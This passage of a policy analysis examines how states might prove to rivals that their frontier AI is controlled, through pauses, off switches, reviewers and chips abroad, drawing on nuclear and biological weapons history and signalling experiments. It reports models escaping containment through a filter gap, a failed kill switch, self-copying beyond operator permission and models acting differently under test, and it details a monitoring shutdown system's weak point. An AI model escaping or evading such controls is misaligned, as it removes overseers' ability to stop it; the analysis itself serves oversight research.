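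Lifland is more impressed by another of Anthropic's steps, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. If Anthropic did this throughout a period of very fast progress, the forecasters expect it would push back full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. But outsiders would find the waiting period even harder to confirm than the delay, because only Anthropic knows which models its researchers are using.

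A rival can't easily confirm the delay either. Other research continued, so the company's data centres were presumably still busy and a satellite photograph would show nothing unusual. Reading Amodei's essay can't replace observing the delay. Even Mowshowitz (2026), a sympathetic reader, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

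The larger problem is that a developer that can't control its AI may lose less from a pause than one that can. The first can use the time to repair its AI, while the second gives up progress and gets little in return. To be a good signal of control, a pause should set back the developer without control more. A pause is better evidence that the company's leaders are cautious than that their AI is under control. Postponing a training run also requires nothing of the AI, so it doesn't show that engineers could stop a model that was already running.

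OpenAI's pauses are even harder to interpret as proof of control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the filter that limits which internet addresses a computer can look up, and the kill switch then failed. Anyone who asked why OpenAI had paused would have learned of both failures.

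In an earlier slowdown, in August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cited preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. The slowdown might have reassured a foreign government that feared an accident, but one that feared domination learned from the statement that an American company might soon have a powerful cyberweapon.

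A pause can suggest at first that a developer lacks control of its AI, and later that it has control. Suppose a rival puts the chance that a developer's AI is uncontrolled at 0.4. It thinks that 30% of developers with uncontrolled AI would pause, compared with 10% of those with controlled AI. When it hears of a pause, its estimate rises to 0.67. If it expects repairs during the pause to fix half of the uncontrolled systems, its estimate for the period after the pause is 0.33. That is lower than before the announcement but still just high enough for an attack. Any later reassurance also depends on repairs that the rival can't see.

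A pause probably reassures a rival most after a public accident, because the rival has already taken the failure into account and would think worse of a developer that kept training than of one that stopped. CSET recommends that officials discuss signals with competitor nations in advance, to clarify what each side assumes. Pauses seem a good subject for such talks, because a rival could easily take one as an admission of failure.

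It is also unclear whether a rival can learn anything about a government from a company's pause. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced slowdowns in September. That month, President Trump played down the need to slow and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the companies were not carrying out government policy. The pauses are therefore less likely to be a government ruse, but the government might press the companies to resume.

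One company also cannot show that its competitors' AI is under control. Suppose a country has three leading developers and its rival thinks that each has a 0.1 chance of having uncontrolled AI, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 0.27. If one developer proved that its AI was under control, that chance would fall only to 0.19.

A pause ordered by the government would cover all three. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Such a pause would mainly show an intention to negotiate, but it would also show that the government could make its own companies stop, which no company can show by pausing alone.

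### Off switches

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the work its models do for research and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news article, monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of a model in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job tries to generate output, the system checks its permission and refuses. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because a store of recent permissions takes time to update, and OpenAI hopes to make it immediate.

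The Chinese article shows that this kind of announcement can reach a rival's public within days. But readers can't watch the switch work, and a company with a faulty switch could publish the same number. The 35 seconds also begin only when Control Room receives the order, so they leave out the slowest part of the process. OpenAI apparently took weeks to notice the Medicare breach, for example. A model that had copied itself to somebody else's computers could also run without OpenAI's permission.

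Public drills, like the one for foreign diplomats imagined earlier, would be better evidence. Suppose outsiders choose five moments when engineers must stop a large model. If a sound switch works 99% of the time and a faulty one works 60% of the time, the sound switch has about a 95% chance of passing all five drills, and the faulty one about 8%. But the drills would only show that the model stops when it has no particular reason to resist.

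Describing the mechanism also creates a risk. According to 凤凰网, if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests that depend on it until service returns. This is a sensible precaution against a runaway model, but a saboteur could learn from the description that disabling one system could stop all of OpenAI's frontier research.

A rival might find that weakness reassuring. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a world in which states keep each other's AI in check by threatening sabotage. They think security there would have to be strong enough to keep AI away from terrorists, yet weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's projects. A switch that a rival could trip would allow such sabotage. But few governments would knowingly leave one in place, and OpenAI could redesign or remove Control Room without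 outsiders noticing.

Barnett and Scher prefer a much larger "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development whenever governments decide to. They want it to be international, but a single state could build its own part by passing a law that lets it close data centres and then closing several for an afternoon. A rival could read the law and might be able to detect the drop in electricity use. The exercise would show that companies obey their government while revealing little about how the models work.

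### Invited reviewers

A sender can also let in reviewers it chooses, who report to the public, without admitting anyone from the rival. Amodei proposes a law requiring frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators and give them roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators would judge whether a company's risk controls are adequate and check that the controls operate as described. Lifland supports the proposal.

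A company can give evidence that its AI is under control by inviting reviewers who are free to publish. A company with poor controls has more to lose by doing this, because it is more likely to get a damaging report. The rival sees only the reviewers' conclusions, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. This protects the company's secrets, but the rival has to rely on the reviewers' judgement. The company could later dismiss the reviewers, but if they had been publishing monthly statements, the rival would notice when the statements stopped.

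Reviewers also need a standard to judge against, and the industry doesn't yet have a good one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are full arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, but it accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be difficult. For now, a reviewer can report more confidently that a company follows its procedures than that the procedures are good enough.

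A foreign government might also suspect reviewers from the sender's own country. Rendall and colleagues recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. This might help those experts judge whether the reviewers' methods were sound, though it would not let them into an American laboratory.

### Giving safety techniques away

Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, so every state has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. They cite the American decision to share information about nuclear locks with the Soviet Union. They also expect other states to adopt a good solution once one state has shared it. They think sharing this research would signal that a state intends to cooperate and wants to avoid a race.

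Giving a rival a method for controlling AI is unusual as evidence of control because the rival can test it. If an American laboratory publishes a method for making models accept shutdown, Chinese engineers can apply it to their own models and measure the result. A state without a working method can't give one, and if it gives a useless one, the rival will soon find out. The state also can't take the method back once the rival has learned it.

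However, a method that works on the rival's models may not work on the sender's newest ones, which could be larger or built differently. The sender may also have published the method without using it everywhere. Sharing the method therefore shows that the sender knows how to control some AI systems, but not that it controls all of its own.

A gift is not strong proof of goodwill either. If the sender benefits from a safer rival, it would share the method out of self-interest, and an aggressive state might do the same. A suspicious rival may also look for a hidden flaw in anything it receives privately. Publishing the method would help reduce that suspicion, since researchers everywhere could examine it.

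### Chips on foreign soil

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a significant number of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. American developers would still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke a promise of restraint. They propose this instead of an ordinary deposit because a state could wait until it got its money back and then attack, whereas it could leave chips abroad indefinitely while still using them.

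The same arrangement could apply to control, with the sending state forfeiting the chips if an AI escapes. It would have the advantages of a deposit, and it would also let someone outside the sending state cut off the electricity. A host that disconnected the chips could stop any AI still running on them, even if the operators' own switch had failed, but it couldn't stop copies running elsewhere.

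Chips make an awkward deposit, though, because they lose value as better ones appear. If chips worth 100 lose 30% of their value each year, they are worth about 34 after three years, which is below the 40 needed to separate the types in the earlier example. To stop a deposit from becoming trivial, Patell and Guest mention adding to it as the economy grows or using something AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

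The host's physical access to the machines is a more serious drawback, because its engineers might be able to copy the models. Patell and Guest also worry that a very powerful United States could take its property back by force, though the host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips at the first sign of aggression. This worry matters less for control than for restraint, because a government that has just lost control of its AI is less likely to stage a raid.

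| Act | Can the rival see it? | Does it cost an uncontrolled sender more? | What could it give away? | Can the sender undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Yes | Yes, if failures come to light | Little | Not before the agreed date |
| Pause | Mostly just the announcement | No, and it may cost less | Recent failures, new capabilities | Yes |
| Off switch | Only in a public drill | Only in a public drill | How to block or trip the switch | Yes, without outsiders noticing |
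| Invited reviewers | Their reports | Yes, if they can publish freely | Much to them, less to the rival | Yes, but the rival would notice |
| Shared safety technique | Yes, and can try it | Partly, since it may have nothing to share | The technique | No |
| Chips abroad | Yes | Yes, if failures come to light | Possibly the models | Only with the host's consent or by force |

### Which proposals are about control?

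Most published proposals for reassurance mix measures that bear on control with measures that bear only on intentions.

| Source | Bears on control | Bears only on intentions |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Testing models, making them easier to interpret, verification, accounting for chips | Policy statements and votes on the responsible use of AI |
| Patell and Guest | Research on making models follow instructions, audits when someone removes a model's safeguards | Choosing restrained officials, more power for Congress over first strikes |
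| Mazarr | Intelligence on loss of control, work on alignment and control | Pledges not to attack AI projects, restraint in using new capabilities |
| CSIS | None | Fewer military commitments abroad |

CSET's 2023 brief is the most useful source on control. It classes spending on interpretable models as a reducible cost, meaning one that can be offset over time. A developer that understands its models better can find faults sooner, so the spending improves control whether or not a rival notices. Tools that account for the chips in data centres address the separate worry that the sender has a system it hasn't disclosed. CSET's case study of democratic AI is about human rights and civil liberties, and a government could be sincere about those but still unable to switch off its AI.

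In their CSIS essay, Lonergan and Jensen use "restraint" to mean a grand strategy in which the United States relies less on military force and more on its economy. They argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to America, which a Chinese reader might welcome. But they also favour looser domestic regulation so that American technology firms can grow. A rival that feared an American AI accident would probably find this the least reassuring part of the strategy.

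Mazarr calls his alternative to mutual sabotage "Resilient Equilibrium". Its main promise is a pledge by each potential attacker, the United States and China, not to strike the other's AI projects. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for these pledges to be enough. He also wants better intelligence on loss of control, which could make the deposit more useful by revealing more failures.

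His strategy centres on resilience. Like Frelinger and Mueller, he would make AI infrastructure harder to destroy, but he would also prepare society to withstand dangerous AI. That preparation could matter as much as evidence of control. In the earlier model, a rival that would lose 100 if the AI were uncontrolled attacks when it puts the probability of that above 0.32. If better defences halve the loss, the threshold rises to 0.74. A sender with only weak evidence of control might therefore prevent an attack by helping its rival prepare for an accident, for instance by sharing tools that find and repair software flaws. Sharing them would give up some of the sender's own ability to hack that rival.

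## Were states believed when they vouched for control of nuclear and biological weapons?

Foreign governments rarely took a state's word that its nuclear or biological weapons were under control. The United States announced in the 1960s that it was putting locks on its nuclear weapons, but there is little evidence that this changed Soviet leaders' minds. After 2001, Pakistan described its safeguards to American officials, who praised them in public but kept worrying in private. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons but could not convince the governments that mattered most that it had done so.

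| Case | What outsiders doubted | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear locks, from 1962 | Whether someone could fire a weapon without authority | Speeches and budgets, but not the locks |
| US–Soviet accident agreement, 1971 | Whether each side could prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch | Whether promised warnings arrived, but not the safeguards |
| US–Russian aiming pledge, 1994 | Where the other side's missiles were aimed | Nothing |
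| Pakistan, after 2001 | Whether militants or insiders could take a weapon or its material | Briefings and training, but not the storage sites |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Whether it still had forbidden weapons | Most sites, but not the weapons it had already destroyed |
| Russian biological sites, 1990s | Whether an illegal programme had ended | Some civilian sites, but no military ones |

Only the American locks, the 1971 agreement and Pakistan's safeguards are mainly about control. Iraq and Russia had to show that they no longer had banned weapons programs, which is more like a state trying to prove that it has no secret AI project.

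### The locks on American weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. Members of Congress who toured the bases that year were alarmed to find armed allied aircraft with very few American guards.

In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy locks for all the nuclear weapons deployed with NATO commands, including those in American hands. The order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), was secret. According to the National Security Archive, officials wanted to stop an ally from seizing a weapon and to prevent "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Reassuring Moscow was therefore at most a secondary aim.

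The locks soon became public knowledge. Congress had to approve the extra money that Kennedy's order required for the Atomic Energy Commission. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described American precautions against unauthorised use at an arms control conference in Michigan. A journal published the speech the next year as *Arms Restraint in Military Decisions*.

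It is less clear what the United States told the Soviet Union directly. Later accounts, which rely heavily on participants' memories, describe Americans raising the idea with Soviet contacts in the hope that Moscow would install locks too. These accounts and the speech support the claim by Rendall and colleagues that the United States shared information about the locks. They don't show that Moscow received the locks or their designs, or that Soviet officers ever watched one work.

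The locks on American nuclear weapons cost money, and some commanders feared that the locks would fail in a war. But the United States had its own reasons to accept the expense and the risk, so a Soviet analyst could believe that Washington wanted to control its weapons without believing that it had succeeded. Public descriptions of the locks could also mislead, because not every weapon had one. The first locks went on weapons in Europe, and American missile submarines had none during the Cold War.

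A state may install a lock on its weapons but not use it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Dark* (2004) that the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to all zeros, and that they were still zeros when he served in the early 1970s. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. These were launch codes for missiles, not PALs on warheads, but the dispute suggests that the Soviet Union could have known little about American practice.

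Soviet engineers later built their own blocking devices. They may have taken the idea from the Americans, or Soviet leaders may have had the same worries about their officers as American leaders had about theirs. Either way, this is evidence that Moscow thought locks were useful, but little evidence of whether it trusted American ones.

### Two promises that nobody could check

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons "as it deems necessary", which left each side to judge its own safeguards. The agreement did not provide for inspections or the exchange of technical details.

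Its other promises were more specific. Each side would immediately tell the other about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war, and would try to make the weapon harmless. Each would report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, and give notice before launching a missile beyond its territory in the other's direction. The other side could partly check the promise about launches, because a missile that appeared on radar without notice would reveal a violation. The promise to report accidents relied on a shared interest, as in the earlier example of a government that warns its rival about an escaped AI.

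A false alarm in November 1979 showed that the general promise about safeguards did little to reassure the Soviet Union. Data from a training exercise got into the American warning centre's computers, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers found the mistake within minutes, but the story reached the press. Within days, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the alarm had been very dangerous and that there should be no errors in such matters.

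Declassified documents show that American officials drafted a dismissive answer to the Soviet complaint. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser on Soviet affairs, called the draft "gratuitously insulting". He also wrote that false alerts were not rare and that he found the complacency about them disturbing. The complaint served Soviet interests by embarrassing Washington, but Shulman's private worry suggests it was also reasonable.

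In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised that by the end of May their countries' strategic missiles would no longer be aimed at each other. If both sides kept it, a missile launched by accident would be less likely to hit a city. But each side gave up almost nothing by keeping the promise, and neither could inspect the other's guidance computers. Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel pointed out in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997) that crews could reload the targets within seconds.

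Clinton often told Americans that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children. Yet both countries kept large numbers of missiles ready to launch within minutes. This is better evidence of what they believed than Clinton's speeches, and it suggests that neither military relied on the pledge not to aim missiles at the other country.

### Pakistan after 2001

Pakistan's position was most like that of a state whose rival might attack its AI projects. It wanted to convince foreigners that its nuclear weapons were under control, and it feared that some of those foreigners might try to take the weapons. But its main audience was the United States, an ally of sorts, rather than India, its main rival.

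Pakistan announced a National Command Authority in February 2000 to make decisions about its nuclear weapons. A military office called the Strategic Plans Division, under Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, ran the arsenal day to day. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, foreigners worried that the government might fall to militants. They also learned that two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden that August.

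Pakistan's leaders worried about losing their nuclear weapons. On 19 September 2001 President Pervez Musharraf told the country that its strategic assets were among the things at stake in its decision to help the United States. In November Seymour Hersh reported in the *New Yorker* that an American unit was training to seize Pakistan's warheads if the government collapsed. The *Washington Post* reported the same month that Musharraf had moved the weapons to at least six new secret locations.

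Over the next few years Pakistani officials publicly described how the country guarded its nuclear weapons, including the chain of command, the screening of staff, the code locks on warheads and the rule that nobody could act alone. Kidwai lectured at an American naval college in 2006. In January 2008, a month after the assassination of the former prime minister Benazir Bhutto, he told foreign reporters that about 10,000 soldiers guarded the arsenal and that he could not imagine any scenario in which extremists took it over.

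Pakistan kept secret how many weapons it had, where it stored them and how the locks worked. These details would have helped a thief or an American raiding party, so Pakistan had reason to hide them whether its safeguards were good or bad, and outsiders could not judge the safeguards from the secrecy. In the terms of the earlier model, Pakistan was trying to lower the American estimate of p without raising s, an attack's chance of success.

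The United States also helped to improve the safeguards. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in November 2007 that it had secretly spent almost $100 million on this help, which included helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. But Pakistan would not let Americans into the sites where it used much of this equipment, so they could not confirm how well it was working. The two governments also failed to agree on sharing PALs. American lawyers worried about breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable their warheads. Publishing the design would have reduced this suspicion, as it would with an AI safety technique, but no government would publish how its nuclear locks work.

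American officials usually sounded reassured in public about Pakistan's nuclear weapons. President Obama said in April 2009 that he was confident the arsenal could be kept secure. But in a secret cable that February, which WikiLeaks later obtained, the American ambassador, Anne Patterson, wrote that she worried less about the theft of a whole weapon than about someone inside a facility gradually smuggling out enough material to make one.

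Pakistan's assurances may have partly reassured Patterson, who did not expect militants to steal a warhead but was not persuaded that Pakistan could control its own employees. In 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, from leaked budget documents, that American spy agencies had increased their surveillance of Pakistan's nuclear programme and still saw gaps in their knowledge of its security. These private documents are better evidence of what American officials believed than Obama's statement, because he also had to avoid offending a government whose help he needed.

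The case of A. Q. Khan helps explain the concern about insiders. In February 2004 Khan, Pakistan's most famous nuclear scientist, confessed on television to spreading nuclear technology abroad. His customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan's government said it had not authorised the sales. Either it had lost control of a senior insider for years, or its denial was false and its assurances deserved little trust.

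Fear of a raid may also have made the weapons less safe. After American forces killed bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder reported in *The Ally from Hell* that the Strategic Plans Division was moving nuclear weapons more often, sometimes in ordinary vans in normal traffic with little visible protection. Pakistan rejected the report. If the report was right, American talk of securing the weapons had made them easier to steal. A state that feared an attack on its data centres might similarly move its models to hidden sites with weaker safeguards.

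Pakistan's archives on its nuclear safeguards are closed, so historians rely on official statements, leaked American documents, journalists' unnamed sources and *Eating Grass* (2012), a history by Feroz Khan, who had worked in the Strategic Plans Division. This makes it easier to establish what Americans believed about the safeguards than whether those beliefs were correct.

### Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed

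More is known about Iraq, because American forces captured its government's records in 2003, including recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles under inspection. Severe economic sanctions would remain until the Council was satisfied. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) argues that the sanctions were unlikely to end whether Iraqi leaders admitted more or kept denying.

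Braut-Hegghammer (2023) described the Iraqi government's first mistakes in a lecture on this research. Iraqi weapons scientists advised telling the inspectors everything, but Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, decided to declare only what foreigners already knew. Within months, inspectors had photographed a truck convoy removing equipment usable only in a nuclear weapons programme.

Iraq then secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons that it had not declared, along with many of the records. Officials later explained that they had feared an attack if they admitted to weapons nobody knew about. Destroying the weapons was a sacrifice, since Iraqi leaders thought chemical weapons had helped them survive the war with Iran, but it also removed the best evidence that Iraq had disarmed.

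In January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document recorded only 13,000. The discrepancy of 6,500 might have been a bookkeeping error, or Iraq might have hidden the bombs. Inspectors could search many buildings without finding them and still not know which explanation was right.

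Foreign analysts had formed their view of Iraq early. In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was resisting inspections mainly to preserve its future options, and less out of fear of revealing its past. Braut-Hegghammer considers this judgment sensible at the time but says nobody seriously revisited it as Iraq became more cooperative. By 1992 UN inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the only remaining task was to account for them.

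A state that gives assurances can also change for the better. Iraq did, at least in what weapons it had, but its rivals were slow to notice. A state whose AI once escaped might find it similarly hard to convince rivals that it had repaired its controls.

Iraq's later admissions further damaged its credibility. In July 1995 it acknowledged that it had produced biological agents, but its denial that it had put them into weapons was hard to believe. Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in August and began talking to inspectors. Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, describes how Iraqi officials then filled a henhouse on his farm with previously hidden documents, computer disks and videotapes and hinted that inspectors should look there. The officials wanted to blame him for the concealment.

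In 2004 the CIA concluded that Iraq's 1995 disclosures had been a genuine, if face-saving, attempt to come clean. At the time, however, they convinced many foreign officials that Iraq was a skilled deceiver that confessed only when caught. The officials were partly right, since Iraq had just admitted to hiding things for four years. According to Time's summary of a later CIA review, analysts believed Saddam was still lying because he had lied about his weapons before.

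In early 2002, Iraqi officials considered going further and printing their weapons declarations in newspapers. Braut-Hegghammer found in the files that some objected because publication might break non-proliferation rules, expose former suppliers and reveal details of Iraq's missiles. Nobody objected that it would expose a current programme, because Iraq didn't have one. But outsiders couldn't tell Iraq's silence from an attempt to hide a programme.

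The Iraqi government's caution also backfired. Its December 2002 declaration left out some information it had given before, because it feared that someone might treat research with both civilian and military uses as a violation. Critics then accused it of hiding things. Officials told guards not to mention nerve gas, which Iraq did not have, and foreigners took such precautions as attempts to clean up sites before inspectors arrived.

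Iraqi leaders also had trouble controlling their own staff. When they finally ordered full cooperation, ministers spent hours pleading with officials to obey. Some employees hid documents in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the government to fall. Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said that Iraq had no weapons, and he kept asking whether any programmes were still active. Braut-Hegghammer takes these questions as a sign that he could not oversee his scientists. A government that vouches for private AI laboratories could have similar trouble overseeing them.

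Pauly thinks this account blames Iraq too much. In his view, the United States never made a believable promise that cooperation would end the punishment. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in March 1997 that sanctions should not end solely because Iraq met its obligations on weapons, if it did so. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and in 1998 he chose to do without the inspectors.

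Pauly's argument about coercion and intentions also applies to control. A state has little reason to open its AI laboratories if it expects its rival to attack regardless of what inspectors find. So the rival may have to assure the state, in turn, that it won't attack if the evidence of control is good.

The two scholars' explanations also differ from a popular one, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had weapons. UN inspectors had suggested something similar by 1992, and Braut-Hegghammer notes that investigators returned to the idea after the invasion. Pauly finds no new support for it in the Iraqi records. He thinks Iraqi leaders mainly feared that confessing would bring more punishment from the countries already punishing them.

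Iraq may not be a fair test of whether good evidence can prevent an attack. President Bush said in April 2002 that he had decided that Saddam had to go. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into those who think Washington mainly wanted to remove a threat from weapons and terrorism, and those who think it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, even perfect proof might not have prevented the invasion. But the disbelief was genuine, whether or not it caused the invasion. Governments across Europe and the Middle East also suspected that Iraq had weapons programmes, including several that opposed the war.

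Inspectors in Iraq could also learn military secrets. The Intercept (2015) argued that this history gave Iran a good reason to limit where and when inspectors could go, even if it had no weapons to hide.

### Visits to biological laboratories

Russia inherited the secret Soviet programme behind the Sverdlovsk accident. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence and ordered an end to it. American, British and Russian officials met in Moscow that September. According to an American account on the Federation of American Scientists' website, Russia said that it had stopped offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed its test site. It also said that it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut research funding by 30%.

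The three countries agreed on ways to check these claims. Under their joint statement, also on the Federation of American Scientists site, experts would look for equipment or capacity that did not fit a laboratory's stated purpose. The governments would also consider exchanging confidential information about their past weapons programmes. Each side would visit the other's laboratories, eventually including military ones.

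In practice the visitors saw only part of the Russian system. In a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1994), a British minister said that British and American experts had visited five non-military sites since the agreement, starting in November 1992. A later answer, in Hansard (1999), gave the total as four facilities and listed visits only in October 1993 and January 1994. The later count probably leaves out the 1992 visit. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories, and the process stalled in the mid-1990s.

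Observers had already disagreed about what such visits showed. In January 1991, before the agreement, a British and American team toured four Soviet laboratories. Their hosts said the work was for vaccines and defence. The visitors saw production capacity and test equipment far beyond what such work required, and concluded that the Soviet Union had a large offensive programme.

A Soviet team that included Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, visited American sites that December. Alibek wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he saw disused buildings and ordinary medical research, and realised that the United States had given up biological weapons. By his account, other members of the delegation wanted to report that the American programme continued. He resigned and later moved to the United States. Because he defected, his account should be read with some care, but he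 had little reason to invent the disagreement.

Access alone did not settle for either side whether the other had a weapons programme, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. Visitors who already suspected a programme, or officials who had a reason to find one, could treat almost any large fermenter as evidence of it. Russia's own admission and later research by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas confirmed the British and American visitors' suspicions about the Soviet Union, but the officials who disagreed with Alibek were wrong about the United States.

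Yeltsin's admission did not settle the matter for long, because the military laboratories were closed and foreigners were left wondering whether the work had stopped. In 2021 the US State Department assessed that Russia had an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

Inspectors in a data centre might have more trouble than the visitors to these laboratories. Chips running a shutdown test look the same as chips training a cyberweapon, so the inspectors would have to examine the software and records, which the inspected state most wants to protect.

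### How far the comparison with AI goes

A lock on a nuclear weapon has to stop people, such as a thief or a disobedient officer. Controls on an AI system may also have to stop the system itself from defeating them. The system may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a lock that works in front of an inspector will probably work after the inspector leaves.

McNaughton could explain what the American locks were for without revealing any bomb's yield. As discussed earlier, it is harder to show that an AI system is under control without revealing what it can do. Some evidence of control is safe to share. For example, a state could disclose that its rules require two people to approve any change to a model's safeguards. But like Pakistan's similar rule, this would show only what is supposed to happen.

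Nuclear weapons also change more slowly than AI. An assurance about a warhead's lock could stay true for decades if nobody altered the warhead, while a new AI model can make an assurance out of date within months. On the other hand, a government can repeat a drill on an AI system many times, but it can't start a war to test the safeguards on a nuclear arsenal.

These six cases can't show how often assurances succeed. They are well known because somebody published a speech, leaked a cable, defected or captured an archive, and Iraq became famous because disbelief in its assurances ended in a war. A private assurance that worked might have left no evidence except the absence of an attack, and historians would have trouble showing that anyone had planned one.

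## How do people respond to reassurance in experiments?

In experiments, people usually find a reassurance more believable when the sender gives up or risks more to make it, but they respond less strongly than theory predicts, especially if they already distrust the sender. Historical cases show this less clearly because a government may have had many reasons for dismissing an assurance. Experimenters can randomly assign people different versions of the same situation, so any large difference in their answers probably comes from what changed between versions.

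The experiments in this section tested whether people believe claims about what a state intends. Some tested threats rather than reassurance, and none involved AI.

### A game of trust

The most direct test of reassurance is *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), in which Yoder and Haynes turned Kydd's model of reassurance into a game played for money. In the model, peaceful and aggressive states lose equally if a rival exploits their cooperation, but an aggressive state that cooperates also gives up the chance to exploit its rival. The 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, played the game repeatedly in random pairs. A computer made each player "benign" or "hostile" and told the partner only the chance that the player was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In each of two rounds, both players then chose at the same time whether to cooperate.

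In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated and $0.67 for betraying a partner who cooperated. For a hostile player, these amounts were reversed. Anyone who cooperated and was betrayed got nothing, and if neither cooperated, each got $0.33. A hostile player therefore always earned more in that round by not cooperating. A benign player earned more on average by cooperating if the partner was more than 50% likely to cooperate too. The first round multiplied these payoffs by a number between 0.2 and 2, so players could use it to test each other.

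Kydd's model implies that moderate first-round stakes reassure best, because hostile players lose little by cooperating to lure their partners when the stakes are very low, and benign players are afraid to cooperate when the stakes are high. Moderate stakes did reassure best in the experiment. As the stakes rose, the share of first-round cooperators who were benign went from under 60% to nearly 85%, and players trusted cooperative partners more. But fewer benign players were willing to cooperate when the stakes were highest.

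Overall, though, players cooperated much less than the model predicts. At the stakes that worked best, just over 40% of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. When each player had a two-thirds chance of being benign, the model predicts that all benign pairs would cooperate, because those odds justified cooperating even if the first round revealed nothing, but at most 54% did. When the chance was one third, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at moderate stakes. These results contrast with Kydd's argument that peaceful states can always find a way to reassure each other, however suspicious they are at first.

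This caution cost the players money. With a two-thirds chance of a benign partner and first-round stakes of 0.6, a benign player could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating in the first round and $0.65 by refusing. Yet across all the situations where cooperating was the better choice, benign players refused 43% of the time. Those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes think many who refused were assuming the worst, although some may have disliked risk.

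Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials might play better than students. If they don't, a state that waits until after an accident to explain how it controls its AI will be trying to reassure its rival when trust is lowest and reassurance is least effective. A token gesture probably wouldn't help much either, because a state with poor controls could make the same gesture.

### Does the kind of cost matter?

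*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* compared sunk, tied-hands, installment and reducible costs, but only for threats. In December 2017 Quek asked 1,707 American adults, recruited online, to imagine that Country X threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 means extremely costly, and then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

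| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
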